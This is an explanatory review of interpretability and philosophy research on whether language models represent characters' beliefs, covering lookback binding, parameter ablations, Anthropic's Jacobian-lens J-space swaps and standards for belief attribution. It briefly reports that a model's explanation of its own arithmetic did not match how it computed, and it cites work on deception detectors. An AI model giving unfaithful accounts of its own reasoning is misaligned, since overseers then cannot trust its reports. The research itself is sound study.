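The two accounts differ over what distinguishes one answer from another. In the lookback account, the tags of a character and a container lead to the right value, while in the routing account a separate switch selects belief or reality. These claims are compatible, since the sentences about Anna's cup mention only one person and the question about Bob's bottle never asks what is really inside. The belief router may be part of the pointer that starts a lookback, but finding out would require intervening on the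 queries and keys of attention, which Steele and colleagues did not do. A text with two people who disagree with each other and with the facts would require both mechanisms at once.

The routing result also depends on a narrow set of sentences. Models without instruction training answered the reality questions properly only when the prompt included worked examples. A secondary control failed on the Qwen models, apparently because the texts that supplied the directions produced slightly unusual activations. But the main effects appeared in three model families, and the slot also worked with materials instead of colours.

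### A few parameters with large effects

If belief tracking depends on attention finding the right place in a text, damage to the parameters that guide attention should disrupt it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found parameters whose alteration does this. They estimated how sensitive each parameter *j* is from the gradients $g_{ij}$, which measure how the error on story *i* responds to a small change in that parameter:

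$$s_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

They selected the parameters with the highest values on theory-of-mind stories, left out those that were also important for ordinary text, and set the remaining selected parameters to the average of the other parameters in the same matrix. They chose at most 0.005% of each model's parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the share was 0.003%, or no more than about 240,000 out of 8 billion.

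They then tested the models on Kosinski's tasks, which include mislabelled containers and moved objects, each with matched true-belief versions. These are some of the scores before and after the change, in per cent:

| Model | False belief, mislabelled container | False belief, moved object | Average of all eight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 48.0 → 20.0 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
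| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 → 25.0 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74.0 → 73.0 | 60.5 → 62.5 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect, so these parameters do matter. But the damage did not always lower scores on false-belief tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on mislabelled containers and lost most of its points in true-belief versions, such as those where someone tells the character about the change. The falls in score are somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 shares of parameters for each model and reported the one that lowered the score most.

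All the affected models use rotary positional encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. How well a query matches a key therefore depends on the distance between their tokens. The sensitive parameters lay mainly where this encoding has its largest effect on the activations. Changing them shifted attention away from the first token, which normally absorbs a head's surplus attention. Jamba has a different architecture without rotary encoding, and no choice of parameters to change made it worse.

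The altered models also had trouble repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most scored lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Anyone who can't remember a sentence long enough to repeat it will also struggle with the key story, even if she understands beliefs. In a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests that models use their patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The results support a weaker conclusion, that models need those patterns to answer questions about beliefs, as they do for other tasks that depend on finding things in a text. This fits the lookback account but is not specific evidence for it.

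### What models learn first

A model that derives beliefs from facts should be able to keep track of the facts. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved during training. They used the passages from the study of 41 open models, such as the one where David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. They added questions about where the object started and ended up, who put it in its original location and who moved it.

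The Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance on the false-belief task whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, although it trained on 4 trillion. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. The largest learned to report where the object was and who had moved it before it learned to predict where David would look, and its reports were more accurate than its predictions.

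We would expect this order if the model used the facts to work out the beliefs, but the order is only weak evidence of that, because the factual questions may simply be easier to learn. When the 13-billion-parameter model later improved on one test of false beliefs, predicting where an ignorant character "looks", it suddenly got worse at saying what an informed character "thinks". A growing preference for the object's old location would produce both changes.

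The model's answers were also inconsistent. When asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the person who moved it later. When the text ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It made such errors more often when David had missed the move, so his ignorance seems to have affected the model's answers about Marta.

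A network that had bound David to the garage and Marta to the fridge should answer these questions correctly. Rivière and colleagues raise the possibility that the model has several overlapping sensitivities instead of one ability to reason about minds. Prakash and colleagues' results fit this: the instruction-trained version of the same model scored 52% on CausalToM, and 36% when characters could see each other, so it was not among the three models they analysed. The evidence for the complete lookback procedure therefore comes from models chosen because they did well. A weaker model may have only parts of the procedure, or may use it only in some stories.

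### Unwritten but not non-symbolic

If the lookback account is right, Llama answers questions about Bob and Carla without writing out the steps, but it is hard to call the process non-symbolic. The network links a role, "what Bob thinks is in the bottle", to a value, "beer", and looks up the value when the question requires it. The tags don't depend on the particular words, as the answer "oat milk" illustrates. This is close to the computer program that keeps a row for each character, and it meets the definition of binding used here regardless of how one settles the older dispute over what counts as a symbol. It is also a modest kind of explicit inference, since the network first identifies the relevant drink and then retrieves the word for it.

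One reply is that vectors only approximate symbols. The strongest evidence for it comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who studied binding in nine models on tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers copied in the vector from a similar list in which Ann comes second and loves pie, with a question about Ann. Each way of looking up the answer then predicts a different word:

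| What the copied vector points to | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| the second pair | jam |
| whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| the word "pie" itself | pie |

All three effects appeared. With 20 pairs, position reliably determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs, as if the models had located the position only approximately. A procedure that combined all three kinds of lookup predicted the models' word probabilities with 95% agreement.

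The networks differ from a computer program here, because a program's symbol does not become blurred when it is tenth in a list. But the other two kinds of lookup also use bindings, and the blur is a problem mainly in long lists, while the key story has only two places. It would be odd to call an answer about Anna non-symbolic because the same mechanism becomes unreliable with twenty people. The tags are still only approximately general. Prakash and colleagues found that the directions carrying "first" or "second" differed between CausalToM and BigToM, so the network may have several local versions of a tag where a program would have one.

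The stories also call for caution because they follow templates, and CausalToM even includes the rules for forming beliefs in the prompt. A network might use lookups for such orderly texts and something else for a novel. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their combined procedure still worked when open-ended text separated the pairs, which suggests that binding isn't limited to bare lists. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) is a behavioural study with more natural stories, though a program generated these too. It reports that large enough models kept track of people and things more accurately than human readers, and that both became less accurate as the situations grew more complex. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models used lookbacks, and neither study tested beliefs.

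The result is hardest to extend to open conversation. A lookback can fetch "beer" because the story contains the word. If a user writes that she is leaving for the 6 p.m. train, and an earlier message shows that the train is cancelled, no word in the text stands for her belief that it will run. The same is true of how strongly someone believes something, or of a suspicion that a friend is annoyed. Binding might supply some of the information for such a judgement, such as who received which message, while the judgement itself depends on overlapping features of the kind Smolensky and Hinton describe.

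Researchers could start to test this with pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user has seen the cancellation notice. They would ask the model whether she needs a warning, to be answered with only "yes" or "no", and copy activations from one conversation into the other at the sentence about the notice, at the question, or at both. If copying at both places works in some layers where copying at either one alone fails, as in Bob and Carla's stories, the model probably uses a lookback here too. If there are no such layers, and researchers find no tag for the user that they can swap for another person's, the case for a non-symbolic prediction would be much stronger than it is for the key story.

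## Testing whether the knowledge can be reported and reused

A network that looks up Anna's belief might use it only to predict where she goes, or might also use it to say what she thinks and work out what Ben should tell her. The prediction is automatic only in the first case. The easiest first step in telling the two cases apart is to ask a model what a character believes, then ask questions whose answers follow from that belief.

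### Stating a belief without applying it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, *SimpleToM*, from very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The model must answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

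GPT-4o answered more than 95% of the first questions correctly, but only 49.5% of the second and 15.3% of the third. Guessing would give 50% on each. A score of 15.3% is too low to come from guessing, so GPT-4o usually judged the characters as if they had known what only the reader knew.

GPT-4o could state what Mary knew but often didn't apply it when predicting what she would do. We would expect the reverse from intuition. Someone with a purely intuitive grasp of Mary's situation would predict that she will pay, but might struggle to say what she does and doesn't know. Infants in the looking-time studies seemed to fit that description.

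The first score may overstate GPT-4o's ability, however, because every main character in these stories lacks the crucial information. A model that always answers "not aware" would get all of the first questions right. But GPT-4o could use its answer about awareness when reminded of it. With that reminder and a prompt to reason about what the character knew, its scores on the other two questions rose as high as 93.5% and 94.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors may no longer show the gap between the first score and the other two.

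Perfect scores on all three questions would not show whether a prediction is automatic, because a model could give consistent answers by working out Mary's knowledge with a different process for each question. Asking also changes what the model computes. A question about Mary's ignorance may lead the model to represent it in a form it can report, even if the model would have predicted her behaviour without doing so. To find out whether a prediction depends on the reportable representation, researchers have to change that representation and see whether the prediction changes too.

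### How the Jacobian lens finds what a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed a method for testing whether knowledge can be reported and reused, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

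Suppose we slightly change the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This will change the final layer's vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional, and a matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in a final vector changes for each number in the earlier one. In a single text, this depends partly on what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

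$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

A model converts its final vector into a score for each token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. The lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer, after $J_\ell$ has translated it:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

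Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones that the activations dispose the model to output, on average across many contexts. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token, such as "drawer" or "box".

The vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has numbers, so a mixture of enough of these directions could reproduce any activations. The J-space is smaller because it contains only mixtures of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and the next word in the last few. The readings relevant to reasoning come from the layers in between.

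To swap one concept for another, the researchers measure how strongly the activations point along each of the two directions and exchange the two amounts. If *V* contains the two directions as columns and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which reads off the amounts, then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of *c*. If the activations contain 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.4 of "French", they contain 0.4 and 3 after the swap. Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

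### What a swap can change

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar replacements produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

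A single swap can also affect several uses of a concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This is close to Martin Davies's requirement that tacit knowledge be a single state that helps cause every result that depends on it.

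The researchers found the J-space by looking for directions that affect what the model says, so its role in speech is partly a result of their method. Its role in silent reasoning is more informative. For 90 questions with an unstated step, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

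Swaps often fail, though. In a larger test of countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. A failed swap may therefore mean that the model doesn't need the J-space for the task, or just that the direction for a single word doesn't match the representation the model uses.

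### Writing Spanish and naming it

The most relevant experiment used eight short passages, each in a language that the text did not name. For a Spanish passage, the researchers gave Claude tasks of four kinds and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer another question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
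| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, when it does | yes | yes |

The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. But across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect in the other two. Claude can therefore represent "Spanish" in a form it could report while using something else to write Spanish.

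That something else may be very simple, because the swap affected only the question and the model could still use every Spanish word in the passage through attention. A belief is different, because no single word in the key story indicates that Anna is wrong about where the key is.

The second experiment used eleven passages broken into lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage at the same width, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. When Claude only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens found almost no numbers. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, the lens did find numbers, and in one example Claude answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, Claude answered "F", and the lens found numbers at even more positions, although Claude never had to output one.

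The researchers then replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position. The answer "46" became "65", and "F" became "S", but the line breaks didn't move. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because the J-space contained almost no numbers to swap when Claude was only continuing the text. The stronger evidence is that Claude broke its lines correctly without the count in the J-space, and that the count appeared there when Claude needed it to answer a question.

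Eight or eleven passages is also a small sample. If a swap changes none of eight continuations, the true rate of change could still be as high as 31%, since $(1 - 0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$. The contrast between the tasks is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the results don't establish that continuation never depends on the J-space.

### A definition of "automatic"

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of automatic processing in a language model. This fits the sense of "automatic" used here well, because the J-space carries what a model can report and much of what it reuses. Researchers can test whether a prediction is automatic by changing or removing the relevant contents of the J-space and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

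By this definition, a process can be automatic even if the model can report its result. For example, recalling a single fact doesn't seem to need the J-space, but the model can still state the fact. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their definition only partly matches human automaticity. The definition also applies to how a network does a particular task, not to what it knows. Claude used the line width automatically when it broke lines, but not when it answered questions about them.

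The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see a close parallel with people here. They helped develop the theory that the brain contains a global workspace, a limited channel that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they treat the line-width result as an example of information that is first used automatically and then becomes generally available on demand. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. On their theory, general availability is one of two requirements for a conscious machine, but one can accept their point about availability without accepting that theory of consciousness.

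Dehaene and Naccache also have doubts about the parallel. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and their first draft noted that the Anthropic team had not shown this for Claude. The team then tested blends of two countries' names. The early layers represented both countries in proportion to the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activations mostly settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a similar transition, but they point out that activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers only once.

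They caution that people can often report what they concluded but not how, and sometimes invent an explanation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A model that can report "Anna thinks it's in the drawer" and use this in other tasks may, much like Simon's cook, give a false account of how it reached that conclusion.

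### Removing the J-space

Besides swapping single concepts, Gurnee and colleagues removed most of the J-space's contents. They deleted the ten most active word directions at each position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, to avoid interfering directly with its output.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks. Even with the strongest deletion, it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its score on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, summarising texts and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, its score fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer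 directly. Written steps can evidently replace some of what the J-space carries, so a test of automatic prediction must exclude them.

Sentiment classification only requires a model to decide whether a text is positive or negative, which words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" often reveal. A model can still do this without the J-space, which shows that it does not need the J-space to detect emotional tone, but not that it can work out what a particular person feels without it.

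In an experiment closer to that question, the researchers asked Claude to describe a person's experience at a particular moment, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news. After a milder deletion, limited to the earlier layers of the J-space's range, the descriptions were still detailed and about that person, but they read more like logs of events than accounts of what it was like to be there. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Removing the J-space contents only slightly lowered the quality of stories Claude wrote, so the deletion had not simply damaged its writing.

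Claude may need the J-space to put another person's experience into words, but not to know what the person feels. When it writes a log that mentions someone checking the phone every few minutes, it may still represent the person's dread correctly. Another Claude model graded the texts for experiential language, but not for accuracy about the feeling. Claude's descriptions of its own supposed experience became flatter in the same way. A better test would remove the J-space contents and ask Claude what the person hopes or fears, or have it predict what they will do when the phone rings.

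### Whose belief is it?

The lens gives a list of words but doesn't show how they are related, a problem researchers have to deal with before applying the method to beliefs. If the list for the key story contains "Anna", "Ben", "drawer" and "box", this is compatible with Anna believing that the key is in the drawer, with Ben believing it, and with the key actually being there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise the contents of the J-space in ways that the list doesn't capture.

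The lookbacks in Llama, for example, rely on pointers such as "the first drink". No ordinary word stands for such a pointer, so the Jacobian lens might find nothing useful until the model had retrieved "beer". Concepts that take several tokens to write are also hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant of the lens that handles longer words such as "photosynthesis", and another that produces short phrases, but neither reliably shows who believes what.

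A word in the J-space may also reflect the model's own assessment rather than the user's belief, as activity along the emotion directions apparently did in the Tylenol test. When Gurnee and colleagues used a similar message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still reading it. In the version of the model not yet trained as an assistant, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" at the same point.

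Research by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, described by Gurnee and colleagues, suggests that the timing of a question matters too. Models store a person's name or traits in one form while the text is about that person, and in another after the text moves on to someone else. Only the first form is available for answering a direct question about that information. A network may therefore represent Anna's traits at a point in the text where it can't use that representation to report them. If beliefs work the same way, a test of whether a model can report a belief could give different results depending on whether the last sentence was about Anna or Ben.

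Stories with many characters may exceed the capacity of the J-space. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. Many more words were present when they were related, because the model represented their shared category. The J-space could easily hold a drawer and a box, but perhaps not the separate beliefs of all five people in a HI-TOM story. This doesn't limit how many beliefs a model can track overall, because attention can retrieve earlier information when it is needed.

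### A belief-swap test

The experiment with Spanish passages suggests a similar test for beliefs. What follows is a proposal based on the key story, not a report of an experiment. After Ben has moved the key, the text continues in one of three ways:

| Task | Text after the story | Right answer | Answer if it follows the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "In one word, where does Anna think the key is?" | drawer | box |
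| Flexible use | "Ben wants to leave a note where Anna will look first. Does that place normally have a lid?" | no | yes |
| Continuation | "Anna comes back to get the key. She reaches out and" | pulls it open | lifts the lid |

Researchers would swap "drawer" and "box" in the J-space at the tokens after the story, and the model would have to answer without writing any reasoning. For the continuation, they would compare the probabilities of the two phrases, neither of which contains "drawer" or "box". If the model had to continue with one of those words, the swap might change only the model's next word, and not its prediction of what Anna will do. The report task has this weakness, so it is mainly a check that the swap works.

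The swap exchanges the two places wherever they are active, whether they represent Anna's belief or the key's real location. Asking whether Anna will be surprised would therefore be a poor test. After the swap, the model might represent her as looking in the box and the key as being in the drawer, but she would be surprised with or without the swap. The three tasks in the table avoid this problem because each depends only on where Anna thinks the key is.

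The model should first get the tasks right without a swap, including in versions where Anna watches Ben move the key. In those versions, a swap should change the answers in the opposite direction, from "box" to "drawer". Swapping two unrelated words, such as "spoon" and "lamp", would show how much disruption the procedure itself causes. About 60 stories would be enough for a useful negative result. If the swap changed none of 59 continuations, we could be fairly confident that it changes fewer than 5% of them, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

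The possible results would mean different things:

| Report follows the swap | Flexible use follows | Continuation follows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The prediction depends on a representation that the model can report and reuse, so it is not automatic. |
| yes | yes | no | The model can report and reuse the belief, but predicts Anna's action by another route. This prediction is automatic. |
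| yes | no | no | The representation in the J-space affects what the model says about Anna's belief, but not what it does with it. |
| no | no | no | The swap probably missed the representation that the model uses, so the test is inconclusive. |

The second row would be the best evidence of automatic knowledge about Anna, and the closest match to Claude's treatment of Spanish. However, related words in the J-space, such as "handle", might keep the continuation correct after the swap. Researchers could look for these words with the lens and then delete all of the J-space's most active contents. The case for automatic knowledge would be much stronger if the model still predicted that Anna will pull the drawer open when she has missed the move and lift the lid when she has seen it.

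The third row resembles GPT-4o's behaviour on SimpleToM, where it could report what Mary knew but often failed to apply it. However, a model that gets all three tasks right before the swap must have some way of applying Anna's belief. The third-row result would then mean that the model's answers agree without all depending on the representation that the researchers changed.

Researchers should also try the swap in different layers. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence that implied France without naming it. Deleting "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space's range hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the deletion. The false-belief task similarly requires the model to keep track of where the key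 is without giving that place as the answer. A swap in the wrong layers might miss an effect of this kind.

Researchers outside Anthropic could run the test, because the company has published code for the lens and a demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has already replicated some of the original findings on an open model, in work included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

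The result is hard to predict. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context requires, but not for well-practised tasks. They have no method for predicting whether a new task will need it. Language models have had a lot of practice at continuing stories like the one about someone who comes back for a key. But working out that she did not see the key being moved, and so still believes what she believed before, looks more like the questions with an unstated step, which Claude failed almost completely without its J-space.

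## What the results allow one to attribute

Two people can accept every result about Llama and the story of Bob and Carla and still disagree about what Llama knows. Both agree that it answers immediately and that changing the tags on a character or a drink changes the answer as predicted. One concludes that Llama knows what Bob believes, and the other that it is good at continuing text about people like Bob. Another experiment of the same kind probably wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what it takes to know something about another agent.

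### Human answers and human methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Let *A* be someone's action and *M* the mental state that people infer from it by some computation *f*. A model that sees the same action infers $M'$ by a computation $f'$:

$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

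Behaviour-matching requires only that the model give the same answers as people ($M' = M$), whereas computation-matching requires that it also compute them in the same way ($f' = f$).

The case for behaviour-matching is that we apply this standard to each other. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says we would not need to see a lifelong pen pal to infer that he has a mind. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally well. Psychologists also credit four-year-olds with theory of mind based on their answers, without knowing how the children compute them.

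A system can give the right answers without having the ability being tested. In the mirror test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks at its reflection and touches its own forehead. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself. They also describe a multiplication program that stores the right answer to every problem it has failed. Its scores keep rising, but it never learns to multiply. They worry that something similar happens when developers train commercial models on published failures.

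Hu and colleagues therefore favour computation-matching. Nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody can list every multiplication problem, but one algorithm can solve them all.

The standard that a model must compute as people do has two versions. The first requires only that the model use the same computation as people, whatever that is. The second also requires that this computation use a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from actions, as in Bayesian inverse planning. But psychologists have also proposed that people simulate the other person's decision as if it were their own, or infer mental states directly from visible cues. If quick human judgements rely on cues, a network that recognises cues could match the human computation without having a theory. The incoherence that Muchovej and colleagues report in GPT-4o would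 then not make it unlike people.

This uncertainty is also the main problem with computation-matching, since we can't check whether a model uses the human method until we know what that method is. A different method may also be just as good. An electronic calculator multiplies in binary, which hardly anyone does, but we still say it can multiply. Computation-matching is a reasonable standard for how human-like a model is, but it seems too strict for deciding whether the model has the ability.

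### Belief as what predicts behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says that we predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, without examining its gears. To predict what a person will do, we work out what she ought to believe, given what she has been exposed to, and what she ought to want, then assume that she will act rationally on both. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and claims that any system whose behaviour it predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

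To apply this to a language model, we suppose that it knows what Anna thinks and that it wants to answer correctly. We then predict that it says "drawer", advises Ben to leave his note there, and describes Anna as surprised when she finds the drawer empty. If such predictions keep coming true in new cases, then on Dennett's account the model knows what Anna thinks, whether it looks up a binding or relies on overlapping features.

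Robert Nozick objected that Martians with perfect knowledge of physics could predict everything we do without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps we are believers only to less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Only a description of what he believes and wants captures what those movements have in common. Similarly, someone who could calculate every activation in a language model might still miss what its differently worded answers about Anna have in common.

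The usual objection to this standard is that too many things would count as having beliefs. One can predict a lectern's behavior by describing it as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because the description predicts nothing we didn't already know. He does allow thermostats a minimal sort of belief, but points out that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. The more ways a system has of detecting heat and responding to it, the fewer other jobs its internal states would suit. A system whose behavior can be predicted from beliefs and desires across many situations must therefore be complex inside. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes another view, supplemented interpretationism, on which such predictability is sufficient for belief only if certain background conditions also hold.

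Some language models also fail the standard. When o3-mini runs at its highest reasoning setting, we can predict its answers better by assuming that it treats every character as mistaken than by assuming that it knows what each one thinks.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests the predictive standard directly, partly with games of Werewolf, in which one player secretly tries to eliminate the others. Models read a game from one player's point of view, estimated the probability that another player was the werewolf, and made 13 decisions that depended on that probability, such as whether to vote against that player or accept a bet. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some of these answers predicted the rest well. So it is useful to say that these models have beliefs about another player's hidden role. The test doesn't cover what the other player believes,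 which would require a similar set of questions about a character like Anna.

The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats the intentional stance as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what a system really has. Dennett goes further, holding that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the strategy but warns that it can be hard to apply, because a change of context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

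### Conditions on an internal state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for beliefs inside the network instead. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but this doesn't work for a model because it can't receive winnings. They can, however, read and change all of a model's activations. The paper proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

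They had in mind a model's own beliefs about the world, such as that Paris is in France. One can extend the conditions to other agents by taking "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer" as the thing that the model believes:

- *Accuracy*: the state should be right about claims that the model is in a position to know, so researchers should start with easy stories.
- *Coherence*: if the state marks the claim as true, it should mark "Anna doesn't think the key is in the drawer" as false, and it should treat paraphrases alike. This applies to the model's account of Anna, not to Anna herself, who may hold contradictory beliefs.
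- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for keys in drawers, milk in pitchers and trains that no longer run.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state to produce its output, so changing the state should change the answers as a change of belief would.

A state can meet one condition without being a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original statements. Coherence alone is not enough either, because what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth. In the key story, Ben's beliefs are as coherent as Anna's, so a probe that tested only for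 coherence could find either set.

This approach has the advantage that we don't need to know how people compute beliefs, and it excludes a system that looks up correct answers in a table. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to reliability and use, the two conditions that distinguish knowledge from information, while coherence and uniformity go beyond those conditions.

Uniformity is the most debatable condition. A network that represents beliefs about keys in one way and beliefs about milk in another, and gets both right, may have an excellent grasp of what people think, yet it would do badly on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is pragmatic, meant to ensure that researchers can find and use the representation, and that better tools may reveal uniformity where current ones can't. But then whether a state counts as a belief depends partly on how good our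 tools are, which is odd if the question is what the network knows. Uniformity may well be limited in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for truth differs even between positive and negative statements about cities, and the tags that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama also differed between two sets of stories.

### Continuing text about minds

Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationism" for the view that attributing any mental states to language models is a mistake. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a version of this view for emotions, arguing that the empathy users find in a model's replies comes from the users, while the model only generates text that fits the context. *AI and World Models* (2026) says more bluntly that a language model contains no beliefs, feelings or intelligence.

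Deflationists can appeal to simplicity. People have written an enormous amount about what other people think, and a network that learns to predict such text will learn that "drawer" is likely after a story like Anna's. If this explains the answer, we don't need to add that the network knows anything about Anna. Emily Bender and others have argued for a stronger conclusion, that a network can't have any model of a reader's state of mind because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

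Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the argument from simplicity works only if the two explanations compete and the deflationary one is better. Often they don't compete, since we can explain someone's behaviour in terms of her neurons without denying that she has beliefs. Predicting the next word can also require an ability, as when the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about goals and means. People came to track the truth in some areas even though evolution selected them for reproducing, not for believing truths.

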